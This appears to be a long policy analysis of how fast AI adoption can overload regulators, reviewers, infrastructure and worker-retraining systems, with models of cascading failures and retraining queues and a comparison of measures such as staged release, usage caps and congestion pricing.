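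Anthropic sets itself an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. If so, the warning reached the public almost four months late. Reviews can still prompt corrections. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A company can correct a report or move a threshold within weeks because nobody outside has to approve the change, but this also makes its rules easy to weaken.

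### Using the laws that already exist

Authorities can act much faster when they don't need a new rule. In January 2024, automated calls imitating President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later, the FCC announced that a 1991 law on calls with artificial voices covered AI-generated voices. Italy's data protection authority used European privacy law to block ChatGPT four months after its launch. OpenAI restored the service within a month, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

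The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 without needing a new law from Congress. By mid-October it had confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to the CBS News article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

An authority that uses existing powers skips the rule-writing step in the table of delays, and it skips hiring too if it already has the staff it needs. Skipping both leaves 30 months for an ordinary response and 13 for a fast one, so assuming the full 87 months for every AI problem is too pessimistic. But a subpoena only gathers evidence, and a case can take years after that. Old laws also work best when AI is a new way of doing something already illegal, such as deceiving customers. If a company's reviewers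 approve work they haven't read, and the company hasn't lied about it, it may have broken no law until somebody gets hurt.

### Early rules and the wrong target

Rules written early can target the wrong thing. If Congress had legislated in 1824, it might have written into law the mistaken theory that hydrogen caused steamboat boilers to explode. The European Commission's 2021 draft AI law sorted systems by intended use, such as hiring or policing, and had almost nothing on general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. Lawmakers were still negotiating when ChatGPT's release made the gap obvious, and they added a chapter on these models. If they had finished within 18 months, before that release, the law would have had almost no rules for the most important systems.

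The added chapter may have the same weakness. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training computation is easy to measure, unlike task length, but developers keep getting more ability from the same amount, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse guide to what a model can do. Lawmakers anticipated this and let the Commission change the threshold without a new law, much as the steamboat inspectors could revise their rules each year.

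Rules that require disclosure are less likely to target the wrong risk. California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The legislature could pass it without knowing which danger would matter most, and the reports provide evidence sooner if a stricter rule is needed later. California will still need people with the time and skill to read the reports.

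## Whether several overloads could combine into a catastrophe

The overloads described so far did limited damage. AOL's members waited for a free line, and Virginia's data centers were back on the grid within half an hour. A catastrophe, meaning a breakdown of essential services in several countries that lasts for weeks and costs many lives, would probably take several overloads that happen together and make each other worse. The argument that this could happen has four steps:

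1. One surge in AI use puts extra load on many systems at once, such as computing, electricity and human review.
2. These systems depend on each other, so a failure in one causes failures in others.
3. Organizations have given up their fallbacks, such as spare capacity and staff who can do the work without AI.
4. The people who have to repair the damage need the services that have failed.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes *common-mode failure*, in which one weakness makes several services fail, from *propagation*, in which one service brings down another. The two can occur together, but simultaneous failures alone are not evidence of propagation. For example, the outages of November 2026 came within a week of each other, but officials found no link between them.

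### Why a shared cause matters

Suppose four systems each have a 10 percent chance of overload in any year. If the overloads are unrelated, the chance that all four happen in the same year is 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent.

Now suppose that each year there is an 8 percent chance of a surge in AI use, and that a surge overloads each system with 90 percent probability. To keep each system's total at 10 percent, its chance of overload in a year without a surge has to be about 3 percent. The chance that all four overload is then

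0.08 × 0.9⁴ + 0.92 × 0.03⁴ ≈ 5.2 percent

These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much the shared cause matters:

| | Unrelated overloads | Shared surge |
|---|---|---|
| Each system overloads | 10% | 10% |
| At least one system overloads | 34% | 19% |
| All four overload | 0.01% | 5.2% |

Someone who studied each system's record separately could not tell these two worlds apart. The world with the shared surge would even seem safer, because it has more years without any overload. The chance that all four systems overload together depends on how strongly the surge affects each one. If the surge overloads each system with only 50 percent probability, that chance falls to 0.5 percent, which is still 50 times the chance when overloads are unrelated.

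Overloads in the same year may not overlap. A surge in use slows AI services within minutes and overloads reviewers within days or weeks, but it strains the grid only after companies have built more data centers. Because these overloads start at different times, long ones are the most likely to overlap with others. If reviewers are behind for six months of the year, a one-day outage at a random time has an even chance of falling in that period.

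### Shared models and providers

Dependence on the same few AI models is another possible shared cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A small number of models support applications in health care, finance and education, so they can become "single points of failure". A backup model may not help much, because separately developed models can have similar weaknesses. But uneven adoption limits how far one failure can reach. More than half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, while probably less than 10 percent do in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

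*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, expresses the problem as a formula for how closely two banks' AI-driven decisions move together:

correlation = baseline + δ × D₁ × D₂ × overlap

Each D is 1 if that bank has adopted generative AI and 0 if it hasn't. The overlap, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their AI suppliers are, and δ is the strength of the effect. With a baseline of 0.2, a δ of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.8, the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.6 once both banks adopt. The formula assumes a positive δ, which is plausible, but the size of the increase depends heavily on how large δ is.

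No single firm can see this correlation in its own records or remove it through its own controls, as *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out about British finance. Members of a consortium that advises British regulators distinguish fast failures from slow ones in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). An outage at a provider could spread through the financial system within minutes, while similar errors could build up slowly across firms and become visible only when somebody compares them. The slow buildup resembles the hidden debts that Wall Street's brokers discovered in 1969.

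Banks and insurers seem to have made little use of generative AI for critical functions so far, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, also found that few authorities collect data on whether AI makes markets move together, so a growing correlation could go unmeasured.

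A shared supplier in health care has already failed, though AI was not the cause. In February 2024 a cyberattack disabled Change Healthcare, which processed payments and insurance claims for much of the American health system. Pharmacies and hospitals struggled to process claims for weeks, and some patients had trouble getting medicines. Most hospitals kept treating people, partly because staff could fall back on paper and telephone calls.

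### How failures spread

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These technologies are complex, so small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning one step follows another quickly, with little slack. Safety devices can add complexity. Running a system near full load uses up its slack, so fast adoption can turn a loosely coupled system into a tightly coupled one.

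Researchers at Berkeley answered that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are complex and tightly coupled, yet have long avoided catastrophe. Their crews train constantly and treat small errors as warnings. This is good evidence that the accidents Perrow described are not inevitable, but overloaded reviewers lack the time those crews have to look into small errors.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) analyzes mathematically what happens when two networks depend on each other. For example, each power station might need one particular computer to control it, while that computer needs the same station for electricity. A station works only while connected to the main body of the grid, and a computer only while connected to the main body of its own network. When some stations fail, their computers stop. That cuts other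 computers off from their network, so the stations they control stop too, which breaks up the grid further. This continues until no more pieces break off.

For randomly connected networks, their equations reduce to

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

where p is the share of stations that survive the initial failure, k is the average number of connections each station or computer has within its own network, and S is the share still working at the end. For a single network the formula is the same without the square, which is there because each station now needs a working connection in both networks. With k = 4, the formulas give these results:

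| Stations that fail at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two networks that need each other |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

A single network of this kind shrinks gradually as its stations fail and breaks down completely only when 75 percent have failed. The paired networks break down when about 39 percent have failed, and the last 31 percent or so of the stations stop working all at once. Near that point the collapse proceeds in many small steps, so operators could mistake it for a disturbance that is dying out. Hubs with many connections make a single network sturdier but the pair more fragile, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner.

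Few real power stations depend completely on one computer. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later review, also covers networks in which only some members need a partner. When enough members can work alone, these networks fail gradually instead of collapsing. The model supports the claim that fallbacks matter, but it can't predict how many a real economy needs.

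Texas had a cascade of failures in February 2021. Extreme cold froze equipment at gas wells and power plants while demand for heating soared. Grid operators cut power to millions of homes to prevent a total collapse, and some of the cuts hit facilities that supplied gas to power plants, which then produced even less. Water systems lost power, and millions of people had to boil their water. The state counted 246 deaths. The grid operator estimated that Texas came within five minutes of a complete blackout that could have lasted for weeks.

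AI might make such cascades faster. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, failures in physical infrastructure spread over hours, which gives operators time to respond, while failures that pass through AI systems may spread at machine speed. The review also calls the evidence sparse. Physical failures can be fast too, as in July 2026, when the load loss in Virginia took about a minute and a half.

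### Fallbacks and repair

In July 2022 a faulty update shut down the network of Rogers, a Canadian telecom company, for about a day. More than 12 million customers lost service, many people could not reach emergency lines, and the country's main debit payment system stopped working. Rogers's engineers relied on the same network to reach their equipment and each other, which slowed the repair. OpenAI's engineers had a similar problem in December 2024, when an overload locked them out of the controls they needed.

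Repair capacity can also run short because everyone needs it at once. Suppose a software supplier can help ten clients at a time, and each repair takes two days. A single client with a fault gets help immediately. If one flaw disables 200 clients at once, the last of them recovers after 40 days, even though no repair is harder than usual.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes how overloads could combine in its analysis of software flaws discovered by AI. In the Bank's best case, firms and suppliers keep the backlog of flaws stable, but constant patching strains them and causes some outages. In an intermediate case, large firms cope, but trouble at a shared supplier, a telecom company or an energy company hits many of them at once. In the worst case, attackers gain access to powerful models quickly and the backlog rises sharply. Several firms then fail together,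 suppliers can't support all their clients, and the disruption reaches payments and trading.

The Bank gives no probabilities for these cases. It is considering whether the most important firms should be able to rebuild their systems from scratch, or keep a "stand-in facility" that provides a minimum service, which suggests that many firms don't yet have such fallbacks.

### Would shortages stop the surge?

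The strongest objection to the argument is that AI deployment limits itself. Agents need scarce chips and electricity, so rationing and long waits for grid connections would hold back a surge before it could overload everything else. Bengio and colleagues add that the cost of fitting AI into existing systems may slow its spread.

The objection is persuasive about chips and power. A company can't run agents on chips it doesn't have, and a grid operator can refuse to connect a data center. These limits have already slowed some projects and make it unlikely that new data centers will suddenly overload the whole grid.

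Human oversight has no comparable limit. A company isn't billed when its agents use up a reviewer's attention, and under oversight saturation, work continues while errors pass through. Suppose the work that needs review grew 4.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for growth in the capacity to run agents, while reviewing capacity grew by 30 percent a year. The load on reviewers would then rise about 3.5-fold a year. A team that is busy half the time would reach its limit in less than seven months, even if chips were in short supply throughout.

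AI reviewers and automatic tests could delay this. If they took over 80 percent of the reviewing, the same team would have another 15 months. Overloaded oversight also sometimes stops things. When a court can't keep up, people have to wait, because a judge must rule before a case can proceed. The danger is greatest where a reviewer can approve work without reading it.

Caution can also slow adoption. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), financial firms had made little use of advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, insurance and trading. One main reason was that they thought its unpredictability made the risks greater than the gains. But the committee expects that adoption could speed up a great deal as the technology improves and firms' view of the risks changes. It also warns that firms deciding whether to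 use AI agents may ignore harms to others, such as more payment fraud or sharper market swings. Lawsuits and lost customers can penalize careless firms, but usually only after the harm has occurred.

A shortage protects oversight only while it lasts, and it can end suddenly. If the fall in chip rents in late 2026 is the start of a surplus, companies will be able to run many more agents within months, with no more reviewers than before.

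### From strain to catastrophe

Suppose AI finds a serious flaw in software that power companies, phone networks and data centers all use, and attackers begin exploiting it. Thousands of organizations install a fix the same day, and overworked reviewers approve AI-written changes they haven't read. Some of the changes disable control systems. Data centers disconnect, AI services fail, and engineers who rely on AI take much longer to diagnose the faults. After some hours the phone networks' batteries run out, and repair crews can't coordinate. Hospitals have generators, but the companies that deliver their fuel need phones and electronic payments.

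This chain could break at many points. Utilities often separate their control systems from the internet and use different software, so one flaw may reach few of them. Crews can operate some equipment by hand, and neighboring regions can send help. The evidence for the links is also uneven:

| Link | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One surge strains several systems | AI growth strained chip supply, grids and software maintainers in 2026 | Observed, though they did not all fail together |
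| Errors get past overloaded reviewers | Patent examiners with less time approved weaker patents | Observed in single organizations, not measured across an economy |
| Failure spreads between services | Texas in 2021 | Observed without AI |
| Repair needs the failed service | Rogers in 2022, OpenAI in 2024 | Observed, for hours or about a day |
| Organizations lose their fallbacks because of AI | Some doctors found fewer growths without the AI they had used | Early evidence about skills, little about whole organizations |
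| Services fail in several countries for weeks | None from AI overload | Conjecture |
| Society never recovers | None | Conjecture |

The last two links make the largest difference to the risk. Suppose an overload of all four systems, which has a 5.2 percent yearly chance, would have a 1 to 20 percent chance of bringing down essential services in several countries, and those services would then have a 1 to 20 percent chance of staying down for weeks. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then between about 0.0005 and 0.2 percent, a 400-fold range that comes entirely from the two guesses. Even the high end would not be a risk of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* emphasizes that a claim of extinction risk needs an explanation of how the damage becomes permanent despite people's remaining chances to survive and rebuild, and a long outage doesn't provide one.

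Waiting for better evidence is risky because the proof might be the catastrophe itself. A scientific panel that advises the UN (2026) warned in July that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Exercises could reduce the uncertainty sooner. The Bank of England plans to give more weight in its tests to disruptions that hit many firms and their suppliers at once. If firms had to work through a simulated week without their AI provider, they would find out which fallbacks still work and how long repairs take when everyone needs the same engineers.

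## Slowing adoption or adding capacity

A society that expects AI to overload an institution can slow adoption or expand the institution's capacity. Levy Yeyati's model of retraining allows a direct comparison of the two, because both the speed of adoption and the number of people the retraining system can handle are adjustable.

### The retraining queue

In the model, AI eventually takes over 35 percent of work. A tenth of that has already happened at the start, so 31.5 percent of the workforce still has to find something else to do. Displaced workers join a queue, which changes each year by

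Φ − M − μU

Here Φ is the number of newly displaced workers, which follows the S-shaped adoption curve, and U is the number in the queue. M is the number who finish retraining and find work, and μ is the yearly rate at which people in the queue leave the labor force for good. Completions level off at the retraining capacity, Z, following the earlier formula, M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z)). The rate at which a person finishes when there is no crowding, ρ, is 1.26 a year, or about nine and a half months per person. Levy Yeyati takes this rate from the records of American federal training programs. In the table, Z is 2.625 percent of the workforce a year, the peak flow of displaced workers on the slow path.

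| Share of the workforce in the queue | Share that finishes each year | Average time to finish, if nobody gives up | Extra completions a year if 100 more people join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0 year | 78 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 1.2 years | 48 |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 years | 11 |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.8 years | 1 |

Every few years, on average, a worker in the queue gets a chance to leave the labor force with some support, such as disability insurance or early retirement. The worker leaves if the value of leaving, d, is higher than the value of staying, V. Fast adoption lowers V by lengthening the queue and lowering the wages at the end of it.

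Levy Yeyati uses two facts about American workers to set how readily people leave the labor force. About 8 percent of displaced workers in a 2024 government survey had left the labor force. When the government extended unemployment benefits around the 2008 recession, the long-term unemployed stopped looking for work slightly less often.

### What faster adoption costs

On the faster path, the share of displaced workers who exit permanently rises from 8 to 26 percent, an additional 5.7 percent of the whole workforce.

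The faster path also brings the benefits sooner. After five years it has delivered 94 percent of the productivity gain, compared with 26 percent on the slow path. The faster path needs a 12.0 percent rise in productivity to break even in market output. About 8.1 points of that make up for the lost work of people who leave, and 3.8 for the extra time spent retraining. The welfare threshold is lower, at 7.2 percent, because it includes the value of time outside work, which Levy Yeyati puts at 58 percent of the lost earnings, based on an experiment with job applicants.

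Estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, imply a gain of 4.1 to 9.4 percent over ten years. The high estimate justifies the faster path on welfare but not on output, and the low one justifies it on neither.

Scarcer capacity does not always make speed more costly, because more people then give up even on the slow path:

| Retraining capacity, share of workforce a year | Gain needed to break even in welfare | Gain needed to break even in market output |
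|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

When capacity is 1.31 percent, the share of displaced workers who leave is 24.4 percent on the slow path and 45.3 percent on the fast one. The table measures only the added harm from faster adoption, so the lower thresholds at the bottom don't mean a country is better off with less retraining.

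### The congestion externality

The last column of the first table shows why firms adopt faster than is best for everyone. When 5 percent of the workforce is in the queue, 100 newcomers finish at a rate of 48 a year, but total completions rise by only 11 a year. Most of the newcomers' places would otherwise have gone to people already waiting. This is a *congestion externality*, the delay that one user of a shared, limited system imposes on others without paying for it.

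In the model, one more worker displaced at the peak of the slow path causes a loss equal to 2.51 years of average earnings. Of this, 1.22 years come from the worker's own transition and 1.29 from the effect on others in the queue. Five years later, the loss to others is 0.46 years. Doubling retraining capacity reduces the loss to others at the peak from 1.29 years to 0.31, and halving capacity raises it to 1.85.

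Suppose a firm would gain $40,000 by replacing a worker at the peak instead of five years later. Average pay in the model is about $74,000 a year, so waiting would reduce the total loss to workers by about $95,000. The firm goes ahead because it doesn't bear that loss. It would go ahead even if it had to compensate the replaced worker in full, since waiting would reduce that worker's loss by only about $34,000. The rest of the benefit would go to other workers in the queue.

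In 1969 the economist Pinhas Naor showed that people who decide for themselves whether to join a queue make it longer than is best for them as a group, and that a toll can correct this. American states already charge employers more for unemployment insurance if their former workers have claimed more benefits. This acts as a mild toll on layoffs, but it doesn't rise when retraining programs are crowded.

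### How far the model can be trusted

Nobody has measured Z, the number that matters most. Levy Yeyati treats it as a scenario and assumes the shape of the completion formula, although a different common formula gives almost the same welfare threshold (7.4 percent). The main federal program trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 program year, whereas a capacity of 2.625 percent of the American workforce would be about 4.5 million workers a year. Most people who lose a job find another without a government course, so true capacity is far above the program's figure, but we can't tell from the model how far.

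The welfare threshold also depends heavily on the share of work that AI automates. It falls to 3.8 percent if that share is 25 percent instead of 35, and rises to 9.9 percent if it is 45. The model assumes that automated work always displaces people, but Levy Yeyati cites French firms where adopting AI raised employment on average. It also treats everyone in the queue as an average worker, although 18 percent of displaced workers aged 55 to 67 had left the labor force, compared with 4 percent of those under 35.

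In the model, a single sector absorbs everyone who finishes retraining, and AI does not raise productivity there. AI might actually create jobs in some places and eliminate them in others, which would change the wages people return to and the skills they need. Making it easier for the sector to absorb workers moves the welfare threshold only slightly, to between 7.7 and 8.0 percent.

In the model, AI doesn't help with retraining, which is probably the assumption most open to challenge. An AI tutor can teach thousands of people at once, and if it doubled retraining capacity from the start, the welfare threshold would fall from 7.2 to 3.4 percent. But the Turkish students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot did worse on their exam, so the tutor would have to be good. Teaching also may not be the bottleneck. Trainee nurses need supervised time with patients, and graduates of any course need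 employers who are hiring.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Inefficient Automation*, using a model with no ceiling on retraining. Displaced workers in the model can't borrow against their future wages, so they are poorest when automation moves fastest, and firms ignore this. The best policy Beraja and Zorzi find is a tax on automation that starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway, instead of 16.

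Workers in automated jobs gain 0.80 percent in welfare from this tax, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is 0.20 percent. An earlier draft of the same paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), put it at 4 percent. This twentyfold revision is a good reason to trust the direction of such results more than their size. Giving the average automated worker the same benefit through direct payments instead would cost about $20,000 per worker.

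Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, calculate that a tax of 7.5 to 10 percent on the automation of routine jobs would have been justified in the United States between 1985 and 1995, followed by a gradual phase-out. They find no gain, however, from slowing technological progress. A small tax mainly deters uses that were barely worthwhile, and the government can return the revenue, whereas slower progress makes every use more expensive and raises no revenue. If they are right, concern about displaced workers is a reason to pace the deployment of AI but not to slow research on it. Their model assumes, though, that workers move to new jobs at a steady rate, however many others are looking for work.

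Some models of AI and growth leave out the queue for retraining. *GATE* (2025), for example, assumes that workers either move freely between tasks or cannot move at all, and leaves realistic retraining for later work.

### The case against delay

Delaying adoption has costs that are easy to overlook because they never appear as an expense. In Levy Yeyati's comparison, if AI eventually raises productivity by 7.2 percent, an economy on the slow path produces almost 5 percent less per worker in the fifth year than one on the fast path, before counting the costs of transition. Some of that lost output would have paid for medical care or retraining.

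Delaying official adoption may also fail to slow use. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), based on interviews with people who work in critical infrastructure, describes staff who use unapproved AI tools because their organizations take too long to provide approved ones. One interviewee said of five-year planning cycles that "you're not nimble enough to take advantage of an emerging technology". Another expected people's personal subscriptions to end once the company bought an official tool. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that an organization that bans AI tools can still face much of the extra review work, with no record of where it came from.

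David Mussington, a former federal cybersecurity official who teaches at the University of Maryland, calls the problem of delaying AI adoption the "deferral trap". According to SC World's *The deferral trap*, institutions that wait fall behind attackers, who don't wait for procurement reviews. These institutions also fail to develop staff who can supervise AI, since people learn this by using it, and they leave others to write the standards. Mussington recommends adopting AI quickly but with safeguards, including human judgment before any consequential output takes effect.

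The argument is persuasive for cyber defense, where attackers set the pace. It is weaker where nobody is attacking, as when an insurer decides whether to automate its claims department this year or in three years. Requiring human judgment also brings back the limit on reviewers' time. And building expertise doesn't require full-scale use, since a team can learn a good deal from supervising two agents.

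Adopting AI too quickly can slow later adoption. *When Task Structure Is Ignored*, a simulation study of AI adoption inside firms, describes a cycle in which managers delegate work to AI before they understand the tasks well enough, risks build up, and the firm then restricts its use of AI. In the model in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, a firm with weak controls over its AI and much to lose from a security breach deploys less AI than would be best. In both studies, better preparation allows more adoption.

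### Five ways to close the gap

The measures that governments and companies can use differ most in how soon they work and who can take them:

| Measure | How soon it works | Main cost | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Immediately, for a new model | Most users wait, and rivals may not | The developer |
| Usage caps | The same day | Useful work goes undone or elsewhere | The provider, or whoever receives the work |
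| Congestion pricing | Days to weeks | Higher bills for users who can't change their hours | The provider, or a government for shared systems |
| Standing reserve | Immediately, if it already exists | Paying for capacity that is mostly idle | Operators, and regulators who require it |
| Capacity built ahead of demand | Months to ten years | Waste if the demand doesn't come | Investors, utilities and governments |

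*Staged release* gives a small group access to a model before everyone else. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at hacking to release broadly. Anthropic gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws first, but the findings came in faster than maintainers could handle them, so the delay helped defenders only as far as they had the capacity to use it.

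Staged release also depends on others not having the same capability. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, but two recent graduates published their own replica after six. The Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology, where Mussington is a fellow, makes a similar objection about Mythos. It describes AI hacking as a four-layer process and argues that freely available models can already handle the first three, so restricting one model does little. This argument would be decisive only if the fourth layer were also easy without Mythos, because an attack needs all four.

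*Usage caps* are a form of load shedding that users know about in advance. In April 2026 GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to several individual plans for Copilot, its AI coding assistant, tightened limits for existing subscribers, and removed the most powerful models from the cheaper plan. Agents were running for so long that a handful of requests could cost more than a month's subscription. GitHub offered refunds to subscribers who wanted to leave. The caps didn't solve the pricing problem, and the company moved to charging by use in June. Directions on Microsoft (2026) advised customers to closely watch how the change affected their budgets.

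Usage caps can be easy to lift. When Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, it doubled the five-hour limits for its coding tool the same day and stopped reducing them at busy times. It announced a further 25 percent increase in weekly limits from September 14 (Saini, 2026, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*).

*Congestion pricing* charges more when a system is busy, to encourage users to postpone work that can wait. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had offered discounts of 50 to 75 percent at night, The News reports in *Chinese AI DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%*. In August 2026 it began charging $1.32 per million tokens of output at peak hours and half that at other times, according to Fortune (2026). The peak price was more than four times the old price and the off-peak price was more than twice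 the old price, so much of the change was an ordinary price increase.

DeepSeek's peak hours ran from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026). The afternoon period was 8 a.m. to noon in Paris, so French users had peak prices in the morning and off-peak prices in the afternoon, as Journal du Net's *Le prix de votre IA dépend maintenant de l'heure qu'il est* (2026) points out. Within a week DeepSeek had dropped peak prices at weekends, Jin (2026) reports in *DeepSeek снова меняет цены после недавнего повышения в 11 раз*.

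It is unclear how much work the price moved, but a moderate shift can remove the need for new chips. Suppose a provider can serve 100 units an hour, and demand is 130 during seven peak hours and 60 during the other seventeen. If 23 percent of the peak work moves, demand falls to about 100 in the peak hours and rises to about 72 in the others, which the existing chips can serve. Agents that can run overnight make such a shift easier. When Stockholm tested a charge for driving into the city in 2006, traffic across the boundary fell by about 20 percent. Most of that traffic came back when the trial ended, and traffic fell again when the charge became permanent in 2007.

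A *standing reserve* is capacity that an operator keeps idle for emergencies. On October 19, 1987, record trading overwhelmed the New York Stock Exchange, which reported some trades more than an hour late. The Exchange then kept enough computing capacity for several times its normal volume. On October 28, 1997, its systems handled 1.2 billion shares, more than twice the daily average. The idle computers cost little compared with the value of the trades. Idle AI chips are much more expensive, so providers keep few of them. Keeping trained reviewers in reserve might be more affordable, since they can do other work until a surge.

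Anthropic's contracts show the value of existing capacity. Colossus 1 was already built and gave the company more than 300 megawatts within a month. Nearly a gigawatt of new capacity from Amazon was due by the end of 2026, and capacity from a 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom would start to arrive only in 2027.

*Building ahead of demand* worked well for Texas's power lines. In 2009 the state's wind farms wasted about 17 percent of the electricity they could have produced because the lines to the cities were full. Regulators had already approved new lines to windy regions before most of the wind farms there were built. The lines were finished by early 2014 and cost about $7 billion, which electricity customers paid. The wasted share that year was under 1 percent. Telecom companies made a similar bet on fiber, and many went bankrupt. Texas had the advantages of a visible backlog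 of wind projects, a single planner, and customers who had to pay whether or not the wind farms came.

Retraining capacity also has to exist early to help much. In Levy Yeyati's model, growing capacity by 5 percent a year lowers the welfare threshold only from 7.2 to 6.5 percent, while doubling it at the start lowers the threshold to 3.4 percent. On the fast path, displacement peaks a little over two years in, when 5 percent annual growth has added only about 12 percent to capacity.

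Slowing adoption and adding capacity therefore work better together. A delay is most useful if it is used to train instructors or fix software, and more capacity makes it safe to adopt faster. An April 2026 version of Levy Yeyati's paper found that the best speed of adoption is below the market speed, but rises as retraining institutions get stronger. The November version compares only particular speeds and doesn't calculate the best one.

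Slowing adoption and adding capacity are difficult to combine because the companies that can slow AI use fastest are rarely the ones whose capacity is short. GitHub and Anthropic capped use, and DeepSeek raised prices, when their own computing capacity was strained. Anthropic then relaxed its caps as it got more chips, which allowed its customers' agents to produce more work for people to review. A provider has little commercial reason to limit use because a court, a volunteer maintainer or a retraining program is overloaded. Institutions that receive the work can set their own limits, as arXiv and the National Institutes of Health did with submissions. Displaced workers in a queue can't limit how many people join it, so a government would have to impose any charge for adding to the queue.
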